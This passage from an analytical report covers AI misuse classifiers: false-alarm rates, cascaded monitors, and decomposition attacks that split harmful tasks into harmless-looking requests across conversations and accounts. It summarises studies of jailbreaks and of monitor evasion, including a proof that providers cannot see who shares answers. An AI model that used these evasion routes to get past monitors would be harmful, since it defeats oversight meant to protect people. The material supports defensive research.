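Axelsson's choice to count ten log records as one event affected the result, and an AI provider similarly has to choose whether to count requests, sessions or accounts. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate per request is f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n benign requests is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f is 0.1%, about 4.9% of benign 50-request sessions contain a false alarm, and so do 39% of benign 500-request sessions. An agent can easily make hundreds of requests in one run. f would have to be about 1 in 50,000 to keep 99% of benign 500-request sessions free of false alarms.

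Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one user's requests tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, the classifier flags every request in 0.1% of benign sessions and none in the rest. This produces as many false alarms as independent errors at the same rate, but the share of benign sessions with a false alarm stays at 0.1% however long the sessions are.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose that 2% of users are security professionals, and that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their requests and none from other users. The average f is again 0.1%. Fewer than 2% of 50-request sessions now contain a false alarm, but 92% of the professionals' sessions do. Correlation therefore reduces the share of sessions with a false alarm but concentrates the false alarms on the people who most need the model for legitimate dual-use work.

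Anthropic expected this kind of concentration from its restrictions on AI development. In the system card quoted by Willison (2026), it predicted that the affected 0.03% of traffic would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restrictions would have affected at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, so the share would have been lower, but still far above 0.03%.

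Repeated requests can also help a provider catch misuse. A classifier with only 20% recall would flag at least one of ten in-scope requests 89% of the time if its misses were independent. But a jailbreak that works once will often work again, so misses cluster too.

### Why two stages help

A provider can lower f by running a classifier that uses little compute on all traffic and sending only what it flags to a better one. The first stage can raise many more false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything.

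Suppose the invented provider adds a first stage that catches 99% of in-scope requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It sends 990 in-scope requests and about 5 million others to the second stage, which has a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the two stages make independent mistakes, the second flags 950 of the in-scope requests and 5,000 of the others. The overall false-positive rate, f, is then 1 in 20,000, and precision is 16%, compared with about 1% for the second stage alone.

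The result of that calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the two stages make errors independently. The harmless requests that reach the second stage are the ones the first stage wrongly flagged, such as a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, and the second stage may well wrongly flag them too. If the first stage also flagged half of the requests that the second stage would wrongly flag, 50,000 false alarms a day would remain and precision would be 1.9%. If it flagged all of them, the first stage would save computation but remove no false alarms. The relevant figure is the second stage's error rate on the traffic that reaches it, which could be much higher than its rate on traffic in general.

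Shared misses have the opposite effect. When both stages miss the same in-scope requests, the second stage misses fewer of the requests the first passed on, so combined recall can approach 96% instead of 95%.

In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. Their final system uses an activation probe as the first stage and a combination of a probe and a text-reading classifier as the second. They found that the two kinds of classifier pick up partly different signals and resist jailbreaks better together than either does alone. This is evidence about missed attacks, and it doesn't show how often both kinds raise false alarms on the same traffic.

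*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a different cascade, in which the probe alone classifies requests with very low or very high scores and only the uncertain cases, about 8%, go to a language model. This combination had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. However, a benign request that the probe gives a very high harm score never reaches the language model, so the language model cannot correct the false alarm.

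### People as the last stage

If human review were the next stage, the invented provider's single classifier would send reviewers about 101,000 alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, each day's alarms would take more than 8,400 hours to review.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. They judged real alarms correctly in 83% of cases. If the provider's reviewers were wrong 17% of the time on both true and false alarms, they would confirm 789 of the 950 true alarms along with 17,000 false ones, and precision would rise only to 4.4%. If the same reviewers checked only the output of the two independent stages, precision would reach 48%, because those stages would already have removed most of the false alarms.

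Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 security practitioners, who attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers". In these cases the tool correctly detects what it was looking for, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java may concern an old system that the company has chosen to keep.

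*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines 115 million network alerts from four years at a US supercomputing centre. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and failed attack attempts made up at least another 27%. At least three-quarters of the alerts therefore identified the activity correctly, but only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The centre's unusually open network may have raised the number of attempts, but the distinction between detecting an activity and detecting harm applies directly to AI traffic. A flag on an authorised penetration tester is correct if the label means exploit development and wrong if it means malicious intent. A company's reported precision is therefore ambiguous unless the company specifies what the label means.

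Although the centre received many network alerts, they could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

Too many false alarms also weaken the response to true ones. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, where a detection tool spotted the malware but staff ignored the alarm. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that feature off. Like Target's, most security teams avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

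*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) addresses detection rules that are not specific enough. It cites earlier work that calls machine-learning filters for alerts "end of pipe" solutions, since they deal with excess alerts after the rules have already produced them. An AI provider can similarly improve its rules by defining more narrowly what the classifier should flag, which reduces false alarms before any second stage has to deal with them.

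### Counting without catching

A company that only wants to know how much in-scope traffic it has doesn't need to identify each request. Its flag rate is the sum of true and false flags, rb + f(1 − b). Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

base rate = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

The invented provider flags 0.10095% of its traffic. With the correct r and f, the formula returns exactly 1 in 100,000, even though 99% of the flags are false. But if the provider believes f is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the estimate becomes about 1 in 8,700, more than 11 times the true figure. If it believes f is 0.11%, the estimate is negative. A mistake about recall distorts the estimate much less. Using 85% instead of 95% would inflate it by only 12%.

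Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such content and f is also 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. They therefore design their labelling prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. They apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and they treat sudden increases as suspect until checked. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential.

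For much rarer traffic, the correction requires an impractical amount of data. To estimate that traffic's base rate to within 10%, the hypothetical provider would have to know f to within about one request in a million. Measuring f that precisely on a random sample would take more than 4 billion correctly labelled benign requests.

Checking a random sample of the flags takes far less work. A sample of about 41,000 would contain around 385 true flags, enough to estimate the number of true flags to within 10%. Dividing that estimate by the classifier's recall gives the total, including the cases it missed. The reviewers would still have to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming just 0.1% of the false flags would inflate the count by about a tenth. The provider would also need a sound estimate of recall, which it cannot get from flagged traffic alone.

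Dobi and colleagues use a more general version of this approach. They sample content with high risk scores more heavily, have a language model label the sample, and then weight each item to correct for the uneven sampling. Every item has some chance of selection, so the sample can include violations that the risk scores missed. They estimate the labeller's error rates on further samples drawn in the same way, because a hand-picked test set could give the wrong f.

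### What each use requires

The acceptable error rate for an intervention depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the table, one unit is the harm of wrongly rerouting a request to a weaker model. The assumed harm of a wrong refusal is 10 units, because Anthropic calls a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal" in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The assumed harm of a mistaken ban is 9,000 units, because it cuts an innocent user off from all their work. Stopping an in-scope request and correctly banning a user are each assumed to prevent 1,000 units of harm.

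These assumptions matter as much as the error rates. If stopping an in-scope request saved 100,000 units, the provider could reroute up to 95% of its ordinary traffic before the losses outweighed the benefits. Anthropic similarly justified its initial block on biology queries by the possibility of catastrophic misuse.

Bans are the hardest to justify from flags alone. With f at 0.1%, 63% of innocent users who send 1,000 requests would receive at least one flag. Requiring five flags before a ban would reduce that to about 0.4% if errors were independent, which is still thousands of times too high under the assumptions below. If errors clustered on security professionals, a larger share of them would be wrongly banned.

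The table uses the invented provider's recall and base rate, on the assumption that they also apply to accounts. It gives break-even error rates for the three interventions. Above these rates, the losses from mistakes exceed the classifier's benefits.

| Use | Assumed costs | Required false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting a request | Mistake costs 1 unit; correct reroute saves 1,000 | At most 0.95%, or 1 in 105 benign requests |
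| Blocking a request | Mistake costs 10 units; correct block saves 1,000 | At most 0.095%, or 1 in 1,050 benign requests |
| Banning an account | Mistake costs 9,000 units; correct ban saves 1,000 | At most 1 in 947,000 innocent accounts |
| Estimating prevalence | No user loses access; an error of 10% in the estimate is acceptable | Can be as high as 0.1%, if the provider knows it to within 1 in a million requests |

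## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

The error rates in the previous section apply to a classifier that can at least partly tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones. In decomposition, an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable alone, then combines the answers. This can leave the classifier with no difference to detect. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who seek remote jobs under false identities and, like honest applicants, ask for cover letters and help with interview questions.

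A classifier that judges one request at a time has no basis for treating the fraudster's cover letter differently from anyone else's. If it flags some of these requests, it flags fraudulent and legitimate ones at the same rate, so recall equals the false-positive rate and precision equals the base rate, whatever the threshold. The harm comes from combining the answers to separate requests, so a larger model or more training data would not help a classifier that can already give each request its correct capability label.

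Blocking a few of the pieces at random stops few harmful tasks. Suppose a harmful task needs four pieces, each indistinguishable from a benign request, and the provider blocks 1% of such requests. If the blocks fall independently, about 96% of the harmful tasks (0.99⁴) still succeed. To stop half of them, the provider would have to block about 16% of the benign requests for the same pieces.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how much splitting helps an attacker. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks involving databases, code repositories, messaging systems and cloud storage. They gave seven AI agents each task first whole and then in pieces, clearing the conversation after each piece. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks were split, the same six refused at least one piece in only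 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks and completed 43% to 68%. Most of the remaining failures were the agents' own mistakes.

Separate classifiers did no better on the pieces. Kothamasu and colleagues showed each piece alone to three guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and all three rated about 97% of the pieces benign. A task had six pieces on average, so if the flagged 3% were spread independently across tasks, about one task in six would contain a flagged piece. But if the pieces resemble ordinary work, the guard models would also flag about 3% of that work, which is far too much for live traffic.

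### Monitors that follow the whole sequence

The obvious remedy is a stateful monitor, which evaluates each request together with earlier ones. It is most likely to work when all the pieces arrive in one session.

An early test used the 50 agent tasks from *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*. Splitting the tasks into subtasks cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. Ordinary language models, shown the subtasks together, classified the user's intent as malicious or not with up to 86% accuracy. Mixing unrelated harmless subtasks with the harmful ones sharply reduced that accuracy. Better prompts and panels of monitors did not reliably help, and more capable models were not consistently better monitors.

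DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, is much larger. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,641 user goals in it. People checked the split versions of its agent tasks, and each harmful sequence is labeled with the subtask at which the harm becomes achievable. A monitor gets credit for any flag at or before that subtask, which rewards early detection but also gives full credit to a monitor that flags the first message before anything suspicious has happened.

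Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tried to correct this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They took 582 harmful and 583 benign sequences from DecomposedHarm, with a median of seven subtasks, and had a language model play both the agent and its tools. In each harmful run, they marked the window between the agent first committing to something harmful and carrying out the overall goal. In one run, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the work without good reason, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

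Their monitors did well by the usual measure, AUC, and those that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on split tasks. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at raising their first flag inside the window. Pramod and colleagues also let a monitor flag up to 10% of benign runs, which is a lot given how rare misuse is. Their results suggest that a monitor with the whole sequence can often recognise a split task, but they give less reason to think it can do so in time to prevent the harm without disrupting many other users.

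### Linking one user's conversations

An attacker can easily put each piece in a new conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared ways of delivering the same pieces across nine models and two harmful goals. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the pieces came in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own conversation. Splitting made little difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

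Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues studied the case of a provider that can trace all these sessions to one user. They needed test questions that a weak model cannot answer and a well-guarded model refuses, because otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split the task. They had GPT-4.1 use an existing set of questions about hazardous knowledge to write thousands of more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% passed, leaving 50 biology questions and a smaller set on cybersecurity. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 was right only 1.3% of the time, mostly because it refused to answer. A weak model that asked GPT-5 for pieces of the answer and combined them was right about half the time.

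To test detection, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues compared pieces of the refused questions with pieces of similar questions that models answer freely. On single pieces, the guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. The same training brought its AUC to 0.89 on jailbreak prompts, which tend to look more suspicious on their own.

The researchers then tried to classify users rather than single requests. A monitor that keeps only a user's latest requests works when many of them are harmful, but a long run of ordinary requests displaces the earlier evidence. The researchers designed a buffer that keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model classify the user from those requests. With Llama 3 70B, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained guard model, it rose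 only from 0.76 to 0.79, so performance depended on the strength of the model as well as on which requests were kept.

When Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues set the buffer monitor to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. When 1 request in 1,000 was harmful, about 14% of its flags were correct, compared with 0.3% for a monitor that judged each request separately. The buffer keeps the right evidence only if harmful pieces look at least slightly more suspicious than most benign requests. If they look exactly the same, the monitor has no basis for choosing which requests to keep.

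Magnet avoids that choice by recording capabilities. Isak and Dressman record yes-or-no entries for each session, such as whether the user obtained a form that captures passwords, or code that sends email. The monitor combines the entries from all sessions under one user ID and flags the user once they have a set fraction of the components of a known attack. Components stay on the record permanently, so harmless sessions cannot dilute it. The monitor also ignores the user's stated purpose, which is easy to fake.

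Because an account's list can only grow, a busy honest user keeps moving closer to the threshold. For example, a web developer may build login forms, write email code and draft password-reset messages over several months, and those are also components of a phishing kit. An account that an app shares among many end users would reach the threshold sooner. The method also needs experts to list each attack's components in advance, and Isak and Dressman assume that attackers stay on one account.

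### Linking requests across accounts

If an attacker spreads the pieces of a harmful task over several accounts, the provider has to find the connection in the requests themselves. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this as traffic arrives. The monitor scores how suspicious each request is, then groups it with similar requests from any account. When a request is itself suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines the evidence from several accounts together. Most traffic never reaches that stage, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

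They hid split hacking exercises among simulated coding and web traffic and compared their monitor with one that judges each conversation alone.

| Benign traffic, relative to harmful | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 times | Single conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
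| 100 times | Single conversation | 55% | 1.5% |

Looking across accounts helped in both cases, but recall was lower with more benign traffic. Live traffic probably contains far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. Refusing 1.5% of benign conversations would mean 1.5 million refusals for every 100 million.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also had six people who knew fully how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. Changing the vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, and ambiguous requests that stayed in a cluster too long caused false alarms. The team changed the monitor to address both problems. People working on a jailbreak also tended to reuse variants of it under different user IDs, and this repetition exposed them.

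TwinGate goes further by ignoring accounts. It uses two encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. One is trained to give similar numbers to pieces of the same malicious goal, even when the pieces are about quite different things. The other stays fixed and keeps the system from treating benign users as accomplices merely because they share a topic. On malicious goals not included in its training data, TwinGate had a recall of over 76% with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

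That result is much better than the clustering monitor's, but the benign requests in the test came from general collections of instructions and conversations, so probably few were for the same things as the attack pieces. TwinGate may therefore have recognised which capabilities the attackers wanted without having to separate an attacker from a benign user who wanted the same capability. Its first author, Bowen Sun, later led a study of this problem.

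### Why the record cannot show who shares answers

Sun and colleagues distinguish a linkable group, the requests a provider can trace to one source, from an access coalition, the requests whose answers end up with one party. Harm depends on the access coalition, which the provider cannot observe. An attacker who uses three unconnected accounts has three linkable groups but one access coalition, while an app that serves thousands of strangers through one account has one linkable group and thousands of access coalitions.

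The proof uses two situations in which three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. In the first, one attacker controls all three accounts and combines the answers, while in the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet. The wording, timing, accounts and order of the requests are identical in both.

Any rule for allowing or blocking requests makes the same decisions in both situations, provided that any random numbers it uses are the same in both. The first request is the same, so the first decision is too. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision matches, and the same reasoning applies to the third. If the provider allows all three requests, it allows an attack in one situation and serves three ordinary customers in the other, and it cannot tell from its records which has happened.

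The argument also applies to everything the provider computes from the record. The model's draft answers, its activations, a classifier's scores and a summary of the account's history would all be the same in both situations. These signals can improve the provider's estimate of what the user is requesting, but they add no information about where the answer goes.

The proof does not rule out that attackers and benign users usually behave differently, which would let a provider make good guesses. To find out how good those guesses could be, Sun and colleagues consider an ideal defender that cannot see the coalitions but has the full history, perfect labels for the linkable groups, unlimited computing power and an exact list of what each request supplies. No real monitor working from the same record can do better.

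### What the ideal defender can achieve

In the hardest case, the defender cannot tell an attacker's request for one piece of a task from benign requests for the same piece. Blocking the attacker's request with probability p then means blocking, on average, a share p of those benign requests too. A task fails if any one piece is missing, so the defender blocks the fewest benign requests by concentrating on the piece that the fewest benign users want.

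Let D be the number of benign requests for each task's least-wanted piece, added up over all tasks, and let B be the number of benign requests that the defender blocks on average. With one attempt per piece, the lowest attack success rate that it can guarantee for every task is:

success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

In the earlier example, suppose that benign users request all four pieces equally often. An ideal defender who can block only 1% of the matching benign requests would focus on one piece and block 4% of the requests for it. The attack would still succeed 96% of the time, almost exactly as often as with random blocking. Focusing on one piece has an advantage only when the defender can block many more requests. Blocking every request for one piece would stop all the attacks while refusing 25% of the matching benign requests, whereas random blocking would have to refuse nearly everything.

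A defender can do much better if benign users have recognisable habits. For example, when the benign requests for an operation keep coming from the same established accounts and the attack comes from new ones, the defender can allow the established accounts and block the new ones. In the data that Sun and colleagues collected, this would stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matching benign requests. If every benign user also appeared through a new account, account age would not distinguish them from attackers, and stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of those requests.

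Most of the arrangements between these extremes favour the attacker. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned benign requests to accounts in hundreds of ways, then applied a rule that blocks newcomers but may block at most 1% of matching benign requests. In the median arrangement, 80% of attacks succeeded, and the middle 90% of arrangements ranged from 36% to 91%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which arrangement resembles real traffic, and the companies know only which accounts they can link.

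A rule against newcomers would also burden honest new customers most, such as a security researcher who has just opened an account. The rule becomes less useful over time because an attacker can try again after a block, while the provider does not learn whether the block stopped an attacker or an ordinary user.

### Ten policies and 91 tasks

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues needed harmful tasks, their pieces, and benign requests for the same pieces. They began with 491 artificial programming tasks that had an unauthorised purpose and that two commercial models refused. They kept a task only if a local model without safeguards failed to complete it alone but succeeded after getting the pieces from a guarded service. Only 262 tasks passed, because many of the returned pieces did not work or did not fit together. This suggests that splitting a task often fails even without a monitor,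 at least for an attacker with a fixed plan and one attempt.

The researchers then rewrote each piece, or operation, as a benign request, varying the language, setting and kind of organisation. They accepted a rewritten request only if the model's answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's version. These matched benign requests exercise the same capability, but for someone who isn't collecting the other pieces. The main dataset has 91 tasks, 365 operations and 11,393 matched benign requests, with at least ten for every operation. Another 1.5 million requests from public sources represent unrelated traffic.

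A monitor might pass such a test just by noticing that different writers wrote the attack requests and the benign requests. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues chose a different one of the matching requests to supply the attacker's answer in each replay, while keeping everything visible to the monitor the same.

They applied the earlier limits of 1% for matched benign requests and 0.5% for unrelated ones. They chose each policy's threshold on one set of tasks and tested it on 21 new ones, with one attempt per piece.

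| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matched benign requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% | 0.498% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts, adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of the history | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.135% |
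| Language model with likely target tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Neutral list of capabilities, judged separately | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic matching to known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact record of operations across all traffic | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

All ten policies either fail to stop the attacks or exceed a limit. The running summary, the best policy within both limits, stops fewer than one attack in 40. By the formula above, about 94% of attacks would succeed even against the ideal defender if it blocked 1% of the 11,393 matched requests and could not tell the accounts apart.

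Sun and colleagues gave the last policy in the table the exact operation that each request supplies, which no real provider knows. The policy resembles Magnet, but with perfect recognition and one list for all traffic. It stops every attack but blocks more than a fifth of matched benign requests, because requests from unrelated users keep completing tasks on the shared list. Keeping a separate list for each linkable group removes the false blocks, but every attack then succeeds if each piece comes from a new identity. A hypothetical monitor that also knew who shared answers could stop every attack without blocking any benign requests.

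The monitors failed because they could not pick out the attacker among people asking for the same thing. They did not misunderstand the requests, since five of the eight real scoring methods separated requests for the listed operations from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. Sun and colleagues tried 1,381 threshold settings on tasks from families that the defences had never encountered, and compared the share of attack requests blocked with the share of matched benign requests blocked. The median ratio was 1.03, whereas the hypothetical provider in the previous section needed a ratio of about 100,000 for half its flags to be right.

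### Weak points in the experiment

The results for the individual monitors deserve less weight than the proof. Four of the policies used a 2-billion-parameter language model that received only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched benign requests opened with a block of background text longer than that, so the model never received the part that said what the user wanted. Sun and colleagues removed the background text in a separate check, and the monitors' scores still barely distinguished the original attack requests from the matched ones. But they did not test a leading model given the full text as a monitor.

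TwinGate was also at a disadvantage in the main test because the version used there processed only the first 64 tokens of each request. A repaired version recognised capabilities better but still blocked nothing within the two limits. Settings that met only the limit on matched requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

Better monitors could match the ideal defender, but they could not outperform it without new information. In the hardest case, even the ideal defender is of little use at a 1% limit.

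### How much depends on the assumptions

The results depend most on how easily an attacker can get new identities. Sun and colleagues let the attacker use a new, unlinkable identity for every request, at no stated cost. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues object that accounts are not free, because an attacker needs different payment details and may have to pass identity checks. They also argue that a provider can notice someone opening and switching between many accounts. They add that providers have banned accounts behind real campaigns, and later evidence from threat reports supports this.

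How much this helps depends on the size of the task. In one set of replays without any defence, the average attack needed only 3.45 requests, each from its own identity. A determined attacker could probably open four accounts even if each took some trouble. But the operators of an intrusion campaign that sends thousands of requests would have to reuse accounts, and the provider could then link the pieces of the task sent from each reused account.

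The number of benign users who want the same pieces matters almost as much. When the researchers kept only one matched benign request per attack request, the running-summary monitor let about 40% of attacks on unfamiliar tasks succeed at the first attempt. With more than 11 matched requests, every policy within both limits let at least 99% succeed. The best place to stop a task is therefore at a piece that hardly anyone needs for legitimate work. Linder and colleagues' content framework rates how often legitimate users make a request, and a reliable version of that rating would help a provider find such pieces.

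Even if the pieces are common among security professionals, they may be a tiny part of all traffic. In one replay, matched requests made up 0.061% of benign requests, and using the exact record of operations would stop every attack while blocking only about 1 benign request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic lowers the average without helping anyone who needs the blocked operations. A provider might still accept blocking benign requests if the possible harm were severe enough, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5.

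The exact record also works only for a fixed catalogue of harmful tasks. A real provider would have to guess which combinations are dangerous, and an attacker could have a goal nobody had listed. On the other hand, all the tasks in the experiment are small, artificial programming jobs that divide neatly into a few parts. Real harmful projects may be harder to divide and may include at least one step that looks harmful on its own.

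### Evidence from outside the requests

Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider could get around the problem by obtaining independent evidence about who shares answers or by limiting what people can combine.

Reliable links between accounts are the most direct evidence. If a provider could tell that several accounts belong to one person, it could keep one list of capabilities for all of them, and an attacker would gain nothing by switching accounts. Verified access does part of this, but it brings the delays and privacy concerns described earlier. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle show that two accounts have the same owner without revealing the owner's identity.

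Linking more requests together can also cause false alarms. If a provider treats all of a large company's traffic as one group, the work of unrelated teams may together look like an attack. The company's own staff could often resolve such a case, and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards allow them to.

Reputation, payments and rate limits also help by making each new identity more expensive or less useful. They could restore some of the advantage defenders have when benign users keep established accounts, but they also make access harder for people who are new, poor or unwilling to identify themselves.

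Evidence of what happens after the model answers can also distinguish the two situations in the proof. When an AI agent works in an environment the provider controls, trusted records of its actions may show several outputs going into the same program. A victim's report can connect accounts that looked unrelated. This evidence often arrives too late to block the first attack, but it can support an investigation and reveal which accounts to watch.

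A provider that can't find out who shares answers can still restrict what the model does with a sensitive capability. It might let an agent test software only inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), or only on systems that the user has permission to test. This protects against some attackers whom no monitor would recognise, though it is less useful when the answer is text that a user can copy. Each of these measures burdens legitimate users and can be evaded, so Sun and colleagues ask developers of stateful monitors to report which requests their monitor groups together, why that grouping should match the people who share answers, and how much it would cost an attacker to start again with a new identity.

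## How classifiers score in controlled tests

Decomposition works because each piece of the task looks like ordinary work. Many dangerous requests don't look ordinary, and AI companies mostly test their classifiers on those. The published scores are high. In one test, the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 flagged every harmful example. How informative such a score is depends on how the developer built the classifier and where the test examples came from.

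### From written rules to a trained classifier

A capability classifier starts with written rules, such as those in the constitution Anthropic rewrote for biology. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The developer then needs labelled examples. Real requests for help with weapons are scarce, so Anthropic generates synthetic ones from the rules and labels each according to the rule that produced it. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic instead started with a collection of harmful exchanges, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and over several rounds it added attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent runs because widespread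 abuse would depend on them.

During training, the classifier gives each example a score, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters to raise the scores of harmful examples and lower those of benign ones. The developer still has to choose a threshold, ideally using examples that were not in the training data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 benign examples and will accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The developer then sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest benign score, and recall is the share of harmful examples that score above the threshold. Because the threshold depends on only ten requests, a few unusual ones could move it a lot. A developer who wants a safety margin can lower the threshold further or label some probably benign requests as in scope before training.

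The last step is to test the classifier on examples it was not trained on. After retraining the biology classifier, Anthropic checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research and that it let through a wider range of benign uses. Both checks are needed because a classifier could pass the first by flagging everything and the second by flagging nothing.

When training and test examples come from the same rules, a high score mainly shows that the classifier has learned those rules. If the rules put the boundary between categories in the wrong place, both sets of labels contain the same mistake, so it does not lower the score.

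### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

The first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked inputs and outputs separately. According to Anthropic, they reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of the attacks that would have got past Claude's own training. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many queries, and they found one. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

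Checking requests and answers separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the request that produced them. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the request. When people tried to break the new version, they succeeded less than half as often. But it also increased computation by 50%, which is a lot for a check that finds nothing in nearly all conversations.

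The two-stage design described earlier dealt with the compute requirement by running the second stage on only part of the traffic. If that part is a tenth, the second stage uses about a tenth of the compute it would need for all traffic. The activation probe that screens traffic first uses very little compute.

Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation, based on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Its refusal rate over a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.05%, which is 87% lower than the first generation's. The two refusal figures are not quite comparable, because the older one is an increase measured on a sample of conversations and the newer one comes from live traffic to a later model. But a sevenfold difference is hard to explain by measurement method alone.

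The evidence on attacks is harder to interpret. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries, the lowest rate of any approach it has tested. This rate isn't a miss rate, because another 198,000 failed attempts by unskilled testers would halve it without making the system any safer, and one successful method, once found, could work many times. The hours are probably more useful because they indicate how much effort an attacker would need.

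A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some jailbreaking methods reduced the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. But the loss varied a lot between methods, which Anthropic takes as a sign that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### What activation probes add

The simplest kind of probe is linear. Let a be the list of activations for one token, w an equally long list of weights, and b a constant. The probe computes:

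score = σ(w · a + b)

The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled exchanges through the main model, records the activations, and finds the values of w and b that best separate the harmful exchanges from the benign ones. The trained probe adds only one multiplication per activation, so the first stage can screen everything.

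Anthropic's second reason for using probes is that an attacker can shape the text of an exchange much more easily than the activations behind it. This is plausible and consistent with the two-stage system's results. But that system combines probes with text classifiers, so its results do not show how much of the resistance to attack comes from the probes.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, which complicates testing. In the public contest before the launch of Fable 5, participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same text classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, trained on the same data. Anthropic gives this as one reason for caution about the outcome. A company that replaces its main model has to train a new probe and should measure the error rates again.

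### The nuclear classifier

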